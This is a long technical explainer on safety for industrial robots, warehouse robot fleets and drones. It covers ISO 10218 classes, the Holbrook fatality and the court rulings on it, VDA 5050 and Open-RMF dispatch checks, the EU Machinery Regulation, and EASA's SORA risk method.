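Part 2 also sets default levels for the safety functions of the whole installation. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop, which halts the machine when, for example, a person breaks a light curtain. A Class I robot may come with a protective stop of level b. Taczała says simpler safety measures are acceptable for such a robot only if the application really is low-risk.

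If a light curtain sends its signal to the robot's own stop function, both have to work, so buying a better light curtain is not enough for a riskier application. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that a stop chain with one link at level b and another at level c reaches only b, unless the integrator knows the actual failure rates. Some Class I designs cannot be improved beyond b or c without changing their architecture. The integrator may instead add an external safety function that does not rely on the robot's controller.

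### A new gripper, then a new part

Suppose a Class I robot packs boxes of paper tissues beside a worker, with no fence between them. The arm can press with at most 40 newtons. Its gripper has rubber pads, and the smallest surface that could press on a hand is 2 square centimetres, so the pressure cannot exceed 20 N/cm². The integrator assesses the application and accepts it.

The factory then starts packing small metal clips, and a technician fits steel fingers with tips of 0.05 square centimetres. The arm presses no harder than before, but the pressure under a fingertip can now reach 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 N/cm², eight times the highest pressure that the Class I test allows for. The fingers have their own motor and can also pinch a hand between them, which the force test on the arm does not measure. The robot is still in Class I, but the integrator's assessment no longer applies.

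Changing the part that the robot carries can have the same effect, even if the gripper stays the same. In Part 2, ISO (2025) contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of tissues, which is large but harmless. If the robot with the rubber pads starts carrying bolts at 200 °C, even a light touch can burn the worker, so a limit on force offers little protection. If it carries open containers of acid, the integrator also needs other rules, because Part 2 does not cover the hazards of such loads.

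The robot's stored settings can also go out of date. ISO counts everything attached to the arm as payload, including the gripper. If the old gripper and box weighed 0.7 kilograms and the new gripper and part weigh 1.5, the old payload setting is less than half the true figure. The train with an unrecorded heavy wagon had the same problem.

In all these cases somebody has to repeat the assessment before production restarts. Part 1 requires the manufacturer to supply instructions for any tests needed after a change of components or equipment that can affect the safety functions. But the manufacturer cannot know what the customer will be packing next year. Nelson Shea points out that many users buy equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 applies to them. A factory that changes its own gripper is in a similar position, because it is doing the integrator's work.

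### Permission to move

The assessment authorises the application as a whole, and the controls then determine who may start the arm at a given moment, and how.

ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article about the standard, describes automatic, reduced-speed manual and high-speed manual operating modes. The operator chooses a mode with a selector that locks in each position, usually with a key, or with another method such as an access code. Each position allows only one mode. In automatic mode, the program moves the robot without anyone's approval. Reduced-speed manual mode limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second so that a person near the arm has time to react.

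In manual mode, a person usually holds a teach pendant, a portable control panel for moving and programming the robot. The pendant has a three-position switch called an enabling device, and the arm can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position, in effect continuously renewing the permission to move. The robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. Class II robots always have an enabling device. For a Class I robot that a worker steers by hand, the integrator must add one if the risks require it.

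The third rule is a single point of control. While one person controls a robot from its pendant, it must be impossible to start the robot from another panel or a remote computer. Otherwise, a colleague who sees a stopped line could restart it while someone's arm is in the machine. ISO lists single point of control among the robot's safety functions in Part 1.

These controls protect a person from the robot that the pendant commands. A neighbouring robot may still be in automatic mode and able to reach the same spot, so the integrator has to prevent it from reaching the person separately. Part 2 covers adjacent robot cells in their own clause.

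### The death of Wanda Holbrook

On 7 July 2015, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia Main in Ionia, Michigan. The plant made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Federal judge Hala Jarbou later described the sequence of events that both sides in a lawsuit considered most likely (Jarbou (2021), in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*).

The production line had six enclosed zones, separated by walls that could rise and fall. During production the walls were partly lowered so that robots could pass parts across them. A robot in zone 130 put hitch assemblies into fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them. A robot in zone 150 then reached into zone 140 and took the welded hitches away to cool.

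That day, a hitch was out of line in its fixture and the zone 150 robot could not pull it free. The robot stopped with its arm across the lowered wall. Holbrook entered zone 150, found the fault and needed to guide the arm from inside zone 140. She took the robot's teach pendant and climbed over the wall.

The safe way into zone 140 was to leave zone 150 by its door, walk to the door of zone 140 and press a "request to enter" button. This would have stopped the zone 140 robots and raised the wall on the zone 130 side. When a light turned green, Holbrook could have opened the door and fixed a tagged lock to it so that it could not close. The robots in zone 140 could not restart automatically while the door was open, and the neighbouring robots could not enter. Jarbou says it is unknown why she did not do this.

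Because she climbed over, zone 140 still had power and the wall to zone 130 stayed down. What happened next is less certain, but Holbrook appears to have moved the zone 150 robot out of the way, after which sensors in zone 140 wrongly registered the fixture as empty. A part that had shifted by four millimetres could cause this error. The zone 130 robot brought in another hitch and crushed her head against the one already there.

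The zone 130 robot could enter zone 140 only if the fixture was empty and no one had requested entry to the zone. The fixture was full, but the sensors registered it as empty. No one had requested entry, but a person was in the zone. The line relied on the doors and had no direct check for people there, so it could not detect someone who had come over a wall. The robot was the right one for the task and went to its usual place. Of the four conditions for sending a machine, only the one on the state of the place was not met.

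Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a workplace-safety summary, matches the accident but names neither Holbrook nor the plant. It says the programming should have stopped the robots from the two outer zones being in the middle zone together, but the zone 150 robot was still there when the other one entered. If so, an interlock failed as well. Jarbou's account suggests instead that Holbrook had already moved the arm clear, in which case that interlock may have worked as intended.

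Within hours, the plant's line had a new program. Opening one door now shut down all three zones involved, and possibly the whole line. Holbrook had entered zone 150 through its door, so under the new program the zone 130 robot would probably have stopped before she reached the wall. The drawback was that a small fault in one zone also halted work in the others.

### What the regulator and the courts decided

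The Michigan Occupational Safety and Health Administration (MIOSHA) issued one serious citation, under a rule that requires employers to develop, document and use procedures for controlling hazardous energy. Inspectors wrote in the citation that lockout "was not utilized". The citation refers to both minor adjustments and regular preventive maintenance, which suggests the inspectors may have had more than this one entry in mind. According to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*, the regulators proposed a $7,000 fine, and inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine.

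Holbrook's husband William sued in March 2017. The defendants included several makers of robots and welding equipment; Prodomax, which designed and built the line; and Flex-N-Gate, a company affiliated with Ventra that had ordered the line. The complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, alleged that the robot "took Wanda by surprise". Law360's case timeline, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, reports his claim that the companies had failed to design, build and test the robot properly. The courts dealt with the allegations one at a time.

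In 2019 the court dismissed one robot manufacturer before the formal exchange of evidence began. The manufacturer's engineer had inspected the site and found none of the company's robots near the accident (Butler Snow's *It Wasn’t Me* (2019)). The two FANUC companies, whose robots did the work on the line, left the case by agreement in June 2021.

In a November 2020 opinion, Jarbou records that Ventra stopped paying workers' compensation in April 2016, arguing that Holbrook had been acting outside the scope of her employment. The parties settled for $125,000. Flex-N-Gate then argued that this settlement ruled out the claims against it, but Jarbou let the case continue.

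Jarbou issued her main ruling on 20 September 2021. William Holbrook argued that Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate had been negligent because the line's program shut down only the zone whose door someone opened. She held that the program was a product, or at least part of the line's design, so he could challenge it only under Michigan's product liability law, which caps damages. She did not decide whether shutting down only that zone was negligent. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), a law firm's commentary, notes that courts have mostly found that software is not a product, and that this decision may be an outlier. Both sides agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under that law, and Jarbou dismissed it from the case.

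Prodomax asked Jarbou to dismiss the product liability claims too, because Holbrook had misused the line. William Holbrook accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. But under Michigan law, misuse protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's own engineering manager had testified that even the lowered walls were meant to stop people crossing between zones. In zone 150, the lowered wall stood just 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a platform in front of it. Jarbou concluded that Prodomax had foreseen the misuse, and she let the claims proceed.

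Jarbou did not find that Prodomax was liable. She wrote that the line was perhaps "as safe as could be reasonably expected", and left that question open. She also did not find that the robot had malfunctioned, although Law360's summaries call it "faulty" and "malfunctioning". The most likely account is that the robot carried out its program after a false sensor reading.

The ruling on misuse is the most important one for designing a dispatch check. A designer who expects some people to take shortcuts around the written procedure for safe entry cannot treat that procedure as proof that the zone is empty.

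### Other deaths in Michigan

Reports on other deaths in the state describe similar weaknesses. In one, from Michigan State University, a worker was kneeling inside a cell when a transfer robot started. Opening the gate should have shut down the robots, but the worker had not put a personal lock on the gate's interlock key. Co-workers found the gate closed with the worker inside, as in Holbrook's case. The key was in place and the cycle was in automatic. A personal lock prevents this because the gate cannot close until the person who fitted the lock removes it.

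In another case, a robot pushed a worker against the dies of an open press. According to Michigan State University, moving the robot away by hand required a code for the teach pendant, and the victim was the only person on the shift who knew it, so others had to wait for someone from another shift. An access code can keep untrained people from moving a robot, but somebody on every shift has to be able to use it in an emergency. The pendants were also on the far side of the cell, and workers had to lift them over the barrier and cross the cell to fetch them, a layout that makes the unsafe route convenient.

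MIFACE, the state's programme for investigating deaths at work, also examined a death in January 2001 that involved a moulding machine and a robot. With Holbrook's, this makes four deaths in one state. These cases can show how a safeguard fails, but not how often robots injure people or whether maintenance is more dangerous per hour than production. Answering those questions would require figures for the number of robots in use, the hours people spend inside the cells, and non-fatal injuries.

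Accident records also leave out most of the shortcuts. Prodomax told the court that nobody had reported any wall-climbing before Holbrook's death. She may still not have been the first, since a worker who climbs over and comes back unhurt has little reason to report it.

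## How warehouse software chooses a robot for a job

Warehouse software decides many times an hour which robot to send for a pallet. The robots in one fleet may look alike but differ in the loads they can carry, the areas they are allowed to enter and the charge in their batteries.

A job usually starts in a business system, such as the warehouse management system, which keeps track of stock. *How autonomous robots are managed* (Tomatis, 2023) describes the next steps from the point of view of a company that sells fleet software. The business system notifies the fleet manager that pallets are ready. The fleet manager rules out vehicles that cannot carry this type and size of load or do not fit the aisles. If several remain, it usually picks the nearest one with enough charge.

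All of this concerns capability, which is only one part of the four-part check.

### What the robot tells the fleet manager

The fleet manager and the robots often come from different companies, so they need a common message format, such as VDA 5050. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) develops this format with the machinery association VDMA. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) describes version 3.0, the first to support robots that plan their own paths. According to *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the KIT institute that leads the technical work, robots and fleet control are no longer an inseparable unit. The drawback is that there may be no single supplier that knows both the robot's limits and the building's.

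VDA 5050 is voluntary, and VDA states that nobody should treat it as a safety standard. VDA 5050 also does not divide responsibility for safety among the robot's manufacturer, the fleet software's supplier, the integrator and the operator.

Each robot sends the fleet manager a factsheet, a machine-readable message that the fleet manager can request again. The factsheet gives the robot's size, top speed and maximum load. For each type of load, it can also give the maximum weight, the permitted lifting heights, and limits on speed and braking. Other fields give the hardware and software versions and the battery level below which the robot should only go to a charger.

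Most of the factsheet describes a model series rather than one machine, and people enter some of the values during installation, so it may not match a truck that a mechanic has since modified.

The factsheet does not include permissions. Its "supportedZones" field lists the kinds of zone rule that the robot's software can process, not the places where the robot may go.

### How an order works

An order is a route made of points and the connections between them, which VDA calls nodes and edges. It can also include actions, such as picking up a pallet.

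1. The fleet manager holds the complete network of routes, including any rules about which robot may use which edge.
2. It chooses a robot and plans a route that contains only edges this robot may use.
3. It sends the route in two parts. The robot may drive the first part, the base, immediately. The second part, the horizon, is a plan that the fleet manager can still change.
4. The robot checks the order and accepts or rejects it.
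5. As the robot drives, it reports its state, and the fleet manager releases more of the route. If no extension arrives, the robot stops at the end of the base.

The rules in step 1 stay with the fleet manager. VDA specifies that "these restrictions will not be communicated to the mobile robot". If the fleet manager wrongly includes a forbidden edge, nothing in the order will show the mistake.

Unlike a train under ETCS, the robot cannot compare its weight with a limit for the route ahead. A VDA 5050 order can include a height limit for an edge, which covers the robot and its load, but it has no standard field for a weight limit, so only the fleet manager can check whether a floor is too weak for a particular truck.

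### What the robot must reject

VDA requires a robot to reject an order if

- the message is malformed or contains an optional instruction that the robot does not support,
- it includes an action that the robot cannot perform, such as lifting a load higher than the robot can reach,
- the robot has no map for part of the route, or cannot reach one of the points,
- the route starts too far from the robot's position,
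- the robot is still carrying out another order, or
- someone has put the robot into a mode that does not allow new orders, such as service mode.

A robot must also reject an order that is too large for its memory, and order updates that are out of date.

VDA classes a low battery as an urgent problem, but the robot can still take new orders, so a low battery is not a reason to reject one. The fleet manager is responsible for checking the battery level, because it should send a robot at or below the critical level in the factsheet only to a charging station.

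It is less clear whether a robot would reject a pallet that is too heavy. It could refuse the pallet as an action it cannot perform, but only if it has the pallet's weight. The standard "pick" action has fields for the load's type, identity and height, but not its weight. An integrator can add a weight field. Otherwise the robot needs a load sensor, or the fleet manager has to get the weight right.

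The robot must also check that it has a map of each area on the route. The order identifies the map but not its version, and VDA makes the fleet manager responsible for enabling the correct version. A robot with last month's map could therefore accept an order to drive through a doorway that builders have since closed. The factsheet lists the robot's software version, but no step in the acceptance procedure compares it with the tested version.

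Version 3.0 lets a site give the robot some of the missing information as zones, which are areas on the map with their own driving rules. A robot must not enter a "blocked" zone, and if it is already in one, it must stop and report a critical error. Before entering a "release" zone, it must request access from the fleet manager, even if its order already runs through the zone. If no answer arrives, it must stay out.

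A site with a solvent store could add a second check by sending ordinary trucks a set of zones in which the store is blocked, and explosion-protected trucks a set in which it is open. An ordinary truck that received an order for the store by mistake would then stop outside. The check works only with robots that support blocked zones, and some cannot process zones at all. It also fails if the fleet database lists the truck as the wrong type, because the truck will then receive the wrong set of zones along with the wrong order.

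### How fleets bid for a task

VDA 5050 covers the messages but leaves the choice of robot to the fleet software. Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating robots from several manufacturers, chooses through a kind of auction. According to OSRF's *Tasks in RMF*, from the project's manual, a program called the dispatcher announces the task to every fleet. Each fleet that can do it replies with a bid, an estimate of the resources needed to fit the task into its robots' schedules. The dispatcher then compares the bids and awards the task, for example to the fleet with the lowest bid or the one that would finish first.

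Before the fleet bids on a job, its task planner works out which robot could do it best, and adds a charging stop if the robot's battery would otherwise run too low. In a sample log in OSRF's *Supported Tasks in RMF*, the planner evaluates two robots and offers one of them at a cost of 45.2.

A fleet does not bid if nobody has configured it for that type of task, or if the task refers to a place missing from its navigation graph, the map of routes its robots can use. It also cannot win the task if calculating its bid takes longer than the auction.

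By default, a fleet in Open-RMF accepts no delivery requests until the integrator supplies functions that decide whether to accept a pickup or drop-off, according to ROS's programmers' documentation, *Class FleetUpdateHandle*. Open-RMF checks that a request is feasible before calling these functions. If no fleet bids for the task, no robot is sent. *Task rejected by legacy AcceptTaskRequest callback*, posted by TheConstructAi, gives an example in which the robots navigated perfectly but every fleet rejected a simple delivery. The dispatcher logged that "the task will not be performed".

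This default protects against a forgotten setting, but the integrator still has to write the rule for accepting a task. An Open-RMF developer writes in *Handling docking request in fleet adapter* that system integrators are ultimately responsible for identifying the conditions in which their system can operate.

### Direct requests to a named robot

A user can also skip the auction and name the robot. In a reply to Odin-byte (2024), *What would be the correct way to implement every robot to keep*, a developer who posts as mxgrey explained that these direct requests do not pass through the task planner and are "simply accepted immediately by whichever robot they are assigned to". The robot runs them in the order they arrive, before any task from the auction. A site that uses only direct requests does not need to run the dispatcher, as mxgrey told TheConstructAi (2023) in *Why when a fleetadapter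 is launched, although the susbcriber to task_api_request is*.

Naming a robot can keep related tasks together. Odin-byte wanted robots to collect several items before delivering them, which meant splitting each delivery into a pickup and a drop-off. The auction cannot link two tasks, so it might send one robot to collect an item and another to deliver it. Naming the same robot in direct requests for both tasks avoids this, but whoever makes the requests has to do work the planner would otherwise do, including comparing the robots and allowing for charging. An integrator who relies on the accept-or-reject functions should test whether they run for direct requests.

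In a reply to ItamarEliakim-R (2024), in *Dispatch Queue vs Direct Queue*, mxgrey advised against using both methods in one system because no single authority sets the order of the tasks. ItamarEliakim-R objected that a direct request jumps ahead of queued tasks with a higher priority.

*Isaac Mission Dispatch*, NVIDIA's program for sending VDA 5050 orders, requires each mission to name its robot and leaves the choice to other software.

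### Three trucks and one pallet

Suppose a 1,200-kilogram pallet has to go from the loading dock to the packing hall, and three trucks are free. A truck would use 10 per cent of its battery to deliver the pallet and drive to a charger, and the site's operators want every truck to keep at least 20 per cent.

| Truck | Greatest load | May enter the packing hall | Battery | Delivery time if it leaves now |
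|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 kg | yes | 24% | 190 seconds |
| B | 1,000 kg | yes | 80% | 160 seconds |
| C | 1,500 kg | no | 90% | 170 seconds |

Truck B is the fastest, but the pallet is 20 per cent too heavy for it. C can carry the pallet but is not allowed to enter the hall. A meets both conditions but would finish with only 14 per cent charge, so it must first gain 6 percentage points. If A charges at one point a minute, charging takes 6 minutes and the whole delivery takes 9 minutes 10 seconds. The right decision is to wait for A, although B would arrive six and a half minutes earlier.

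Open-RMF handles each of the three properties differently. Its planner accounts for the battery automatically. The integrator can keep C out of the hall by omitting the hall from C's navigation graph, so that C's fleet cannot bid. The integrator has to write the weight rule in the functions that accept or reject deliveries.

How the integrator groups the trucks also matters. These functions belong to a fleet, and the planner assigns the fleet's tasks in whatever way takes the least time overall. If trucks A and B are in the same fleet and the fleet accepts the pallet because A can carry it, the planner may give the job to B even if B cannot carry it. Putting trucks with different limits in separate fleets avoids this.

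An auction can even favour the wrong truck. If B's fleet has no weight rule, it bids 160 seconds against A's 550 and wins, because A's time includes the wait for a charge and B's includes no penalty for the excess weight.

If the fleet manager chose the wrong truck and sent it a VDA 5050 order, the acceptance procedure might not catch the mistake with any of the three trucks. Truck A would accept because a low battery is not a ground for rejection, and the worst likely result is that it later runs out of charge and stops. Truck B would accept unless it had data on the pallet's weight. Truck C would accept if it had a map of the hall and no blocked zone there.

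### What a driverless truck does for itself

Under ISO 3691-4, the main protection is the truck's own person detection and brakes. A fleet manager that sends the truck on a bad route cannot normally switch them off.

The standard also distinguishes several kinds of zone. People and trucks can share an ordinary operating zone, and they can share an operating hazard zone if the trucks slow down. Only authorised people may enter a restricted zone. A confined zone is enclosed, with guards and entrances that protect people, so safety there does not have to depend on each truck detecting them.

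Zones in VDA 5050 are shapes on a digital map with rules for how the robot drives, unlike ISO zones, which are physical places with particular protection for the people in them. A VDA speed-limit zone could slow a truck to 0.3 metres per second in a narrow passage. However, the fleet manager sends zones and orders over a wireless network with only "best effort" delivery, and VDA 5050 gives no failure rate for the speed-limit function. If people's safety depends on the lower speed, the site needs a safety function with an established performance level to enforce it.

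### When a wrong order is dangerous

Many wrong orders only waste time, because the truck's own detection and brakes still protect people. This is the case if a truck goes to the wrong shelf in an aisle where it is allowed to work, or collects the wrong pallet and the load is within its limits.

The argument fails when the order takes the truck outside the conditions for which somebody tested its protection. A slippery floor is an example. Suppose a truck detects people 2 metres ahead, travels at 1.8 metres per second and takes 0.3 seconds to start braking. It covers 0.54 metres before the brakes act. On a dry floor it slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, so the total stopping distance is

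0.54 + 1.8² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 1.62 metres,

which leaves 38 centimetres to spare. On a wet floor where it slows by only 0.9 metres per second every second, the distance is

0.54 + 1.8² ÷ (2 × 0.9) = 2.34 metres.

The truck would still be moving at almost 0.8 metres per second when it hit a person standing at the edge of its detection range, although the scanner and brakes both worked correctly.

An unsuitable load also reduces the margin. If truck B weighs 600 kilograms and its brakes provide the same force as before, carrying 1,200 kilograms instead of 1,000 reduces its braking from 1.5 to about 1.33 metres per second squared. It then needs about 1.76 metres to stop on the dry floor, which is still enough. The greater danger may be that the truck tips over or drops the pallet, which person detection cannot prevent.

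The floor may be too weak for the truck and its load. If Truck A weighs 900 kilograms, it weighs 2,100 with the pallet. Its scanner would not detect that a raised storage platform on its route could bear only 2,000 kilograms. A scanner that detects obstacles horizontally may also miss the open edge of a loading dock.

Sending a truck into a different zone can remove all protection for the people near it. For example, a truck may have no person detection because it works in a confined zone, where a fence and an interlocked door keep people out. If the fleet manager sends the truck through that door into a corridor where people walk, nothing on board will stop it from hitting them.

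Even in an ordinary operating zone, the truck may hit someone who steps into its path. A route past a busy doorway exposes more people to this risk than one along a quiet wall, and the fleet manager chooses the route.

### Permissions that expire

A correct assignment can become wrong before the robot finishes, for example if a supervisor closes an area or a technician finds a fault while the robot is on its way.

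VDA treats a released route as final because wireless messages can arrive late or not at all. The fleet manager can send a cancellation but cannot rely on it. If the connection fails, the robot keeps driving to the end of the released route. With 60 metres of released route and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, nobody can withdraw the permission over the network for 40 seconds. A site can shorten this period by releasing shorter stretches, but the robot may then have to slow down and wait for the next one.

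Cancelling a mission can be even slower. When a user cancels a running mission in *Isaac Mission Dispatch*, the program waits for it to finish before marking it as cancelled.

Open-RMF lets an operator decommission a faulty robot, which keeps it from receiving new tasks until someone recommissions it. According to ROS's *Class RobotUpdateHandle*, the basic command leaves existing tasks in the robot's queue. In *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF*, a developer told alex-roba (2025) that operators can reassign the queued tasks at the same time but must cancel the current one separately. Open-RMF cannot hand a task that has already started to another robot because it lacks information such as whether the first robot has already picked up the item.

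A permission that expires will end even if a cancellation message is lost. When the fleet manager grants access to a VDA release zone, it can set an expiry time and extend it later with a new message. If the extensions stop arriving, the permission ends, just as a factory robot's permission to move ends when a person lets go of its enabling switch.

The integrator decides whether a robot stops, leaves the zone or continues its route if its permission expires while it is inside. The default is to stop. If the integrator chooses "continue", the expiry has no effect on a robot already in the zone. The expiry is a time of day, which the robot checks against its own clock, so a clock that is 30 seconds slow extends every permission by 30 seconds.

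In 2026 a developer proposed a similar check for the software inside the robot. *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a post on a forum for users of the robot software framework ROS 2, presents an open-source program called RLSOK. The developer argues that software can remain installed and running after its approval is revoked or the robot's configuration changes. RLSOK issues short-lived execution permits and checks them again immediately before the robot receives a command. The check compares the software release, the robot, its controller and configuration, and the current approval with what was approved. If anything differs, the program does not send the command.

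Checking a robot's permission closer to departure leaves less time for it to change before the robot leaves. Suppose the permission changes once every 1,000 hours on average. If the software last checks it at assignment, ten minutes before departure, the permission will be out of date in about one job in 6,000. If the last check is five seconds before departure, this falls to about one in 720,000. These figures include only changes that reach the records.

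So far there is little evidence that RLSOK works on real robots. In the developer's published test, it approved a configuration with five simulated joints, then reported a mismatch after the developer switched to a different controller. The data did not come from an authenticated snapshot of the hardware, and the developer makes no claim about physical safety. One forum member replied that they had "no idea what this actually does". Because the test sent no movement commands, it does not show whether RLSOK can stop a moving machine in time.

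Even a working version would check conditions only just before a command. If the command is to drive for 40 seconds, conditions can change during the drive, so the robot also needs runtime monitoring and a safe way to stop.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

The new Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It contains specific requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which includes driverless warehouse trucks and other mobile machines that can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement.

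Such a machine must work in an area enclosed by guards or protective devices, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both. Its control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a person gives it orders remotely. The law therefore also puts the main protection on the vehicle.

Where a supervisory function is relevant, the regulation requires it to give the supervisor, the person in charge of supervising the machine, a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and to warn of dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine remotely, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are possible only if the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, for example, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate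 when the supervisory function is inactive.

A fleet manager has a different role from a person who only stops and starts trucks, because it is software that sends them transport orders. The regulation has no separate rule requiring software to check that it has chosen the right truck, but it does require the manufacturer's instructions to describe the machine's danger zones and the areas where it is meant to travel and work. An integrator can use that description to decide which routes to open to each truck.

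The regulation may also apply to the fleet software itself. Its definition of a safety component includes software that a company sells separately to perform a safety function. If a supplier sells fleet software to keep ordinary trucks out of a solvent store, and people's safety depends on this, the supplier may have to show that the software meets the regulation's safety requirements. If the supplier sells it only for scheduling, the site has to prevent a fire in the store by other means.

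## Calculating a drone's level of authorisation

A drone that can carry a parcel over farmland can usually carry it over a city too, but a crash in the city is far more likely to kill someone. European regulators therefore give permission for an operation, which is defined by the kind of drone, how it flies and the kind of place it flies over. Operators have to supply more evidence for riskier operations.

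EU rules sort drone flights into three categories. The "open" category covers low-risk flights, which need no permission in advance. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those that carry people, and treats the drone much like a crewed aircraft. The "specific" category covers everything in between, and the operator usually needs an operational authorisation from the national aviation authority. Regulators have already assessed the risk of some common types of flight in this category. For the others, the operator assesses it with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

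JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, set out version 2.5 of the method in its guideline *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted this version in September 2025, and the official European tables are in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The method aims to keep drones no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aviation. Its targets are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours, or per billion flight hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

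### Ground risk

The operator first finds the drone's intrinsic ground risk class, which depends on its size, its top speed and the number of people below.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
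| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA | outside SORA | outside SORA |

A controlled ground area is one the operator keeps clear of everyone not involved in the flight. A drone has to meet both limits at the top of its column, so a 1-metre drone that can reach 30 metres per second belongs in the second column. Flying it slowly doesn't change this, because an out-of-control drone may speed up. The Class I limits for factory robots work the same way.

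The operator counts people along the planned route and in two zones around it. The first is the contingency volume, where the crew can still bring a straying drone back. The second, outside the first, is the ground risk buffer, where the drone should come down if they cannot. The most densely populated part of this whole area determines the ground risk class.

From 5 people per square kilometre upwards, each row allows ten times the density of the row above and adds one class. A simplified calculation shows why. If a drone goes out of control λ times per flight hour, its crash covers an area A, and D people per unit of area are outdoors below, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is at most

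λ × D × A.

Suppose the crash covers 10 square metres and kills everyone there. At 500 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.005 people on average, so the drone meets the target if it goes out of control less than once in 5,000 hours. At 50,000 people per square kilometre, the area contains 0.5 people on average, so the limit for the same drone is a hundred times stricter, at once in 500,000 hours.

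### Reductions for mitigations

The operator can then lower the class with measures that protect people on the ground. One point corresponds to removing roughly 90 per cent of the risk. EASA gives credit for four kinds of measure:

- sheltering, where buildings protect most of the people below (1 or 2 points),
- restrictions on when and where the drone flies, such as flying at night when few people are outdoors (1 or 2 points),
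- observing the ground during the flight and steering away from people (1 point), and
- softening the impact, for example with a parachute (1 or 2 points).

The credit depends on the measure's robustness, which combines how well it works with how good the proof is. The weaker of the two sets the robustness, so an excellent parachute with poor test records gets the same credit as a poor parachute. Because a parachute can drift in the wind, the operator also has to recalculate the ground risk buffer. If the new buffer reaches a denser neighbourhood, the class may go back up.

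A final class above 7 is too high for SORA. The operator must change the flight or apply in the certified category.

### Air risk and the assurance level

SORA sorts airspace into four air risk classes, from ARC-a to ARC-d, according to the risk of colliding with crewed aircraft. The class depends on the altitude, whether air traffic controllers manage the airspace, whether an airport is near and whether the land below is urban or rural. In ARC-a, crewed aircraft are so rare that a drone needs no means of avoiding them. EASA gives parts of northern Sweden as a possible example. In the other classes, a drone beyond its pilot's sight needs a way to detect and avoid traffic, and the required performance rises from low in ARC-b to high in ARC-d.

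The two risks together determine the operation's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which ranges from I to VI. The SAIL represents how confident regulators need to be that the operation will stay under control.

| Air risk class | Final ground risk class 1 or 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
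| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The higher of the ground and air risks largely determines the level, and a low risk in one cannot offset a high risk in the other. A small drone over an empty, fenced field has the lowest ground risk class, but it still needs level VI if it flies in ARC-d, the highest air risk class.

### The same drone over farmland and over a city

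For example, a parcel drone might measure 1 metre across and have a top speed of 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour). The pilot cannot see it for most of the flight. There are two routes. The first crosses farmland and scattered houses, and the second crosses a city centre. The airspace is assumed to be ARC-b over the farmland and ARC-c over the city.

| | Farmland | City centre |
|---|---|---|
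| Densest part of the area, people per km² | 300 | 20,000 |
| Intrinsic ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
| Air risk class | ARC-b | ARC-c |
| Level with no mitigations | III | V |
| Level with 1 point for sheltering | II | IV |
| Level with 1 more point for a parachute | II | IV |

With no mitigations, the required level rises from III to V. The whole increase comes from the risk to people on the ground, because class 6 would also require level V in ARC-b.

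Sheltering lowers the level by one on both routes, but the parachute doesn't lower it further. Over the city, the ground risk class is now 4, and ARC-c requires level IV for any class from 1 to 5, so the operator has to reduce the air risk to get a lower level. It could post observers along the route to watch the sky and talk to the pilot, which lowers the air risk class by one. The city flight would then need only level III, the same as the farmland flight with no mitigations. But the operator would have to pay the observers, which may cost more than the parcels bring in.

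The operator must also consider where the drone might end up if it flies away. The surrounding area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 kilometres. This drone covers 4.5 kilometres in that time, so the minimum applies. At level II, the system that keeps the drone inside the flight area must have medium robustness if an open-air crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 people gathers within a kilometre of that area. Low robustness is enough for smaller crowds. A festival of 60,000 people could therefore stop the farmland flights for a weekend, so the operator needs a procedure to find out about such events beforehand.

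### How the level determines the evidence

SORA has 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and bad weather. The level determines how robustly the operator has to meet each one. At level III, one objective requires high robustness, nine require medium and six require low, and the operator does not have to show the authority anything for the remaining one. At level V, fifteen require high robustness and two require medium.

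For low assurance, the operator declares that it meets the objective. For medium assurance, it usually also submits supporting evidence. For high assurance, the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim.

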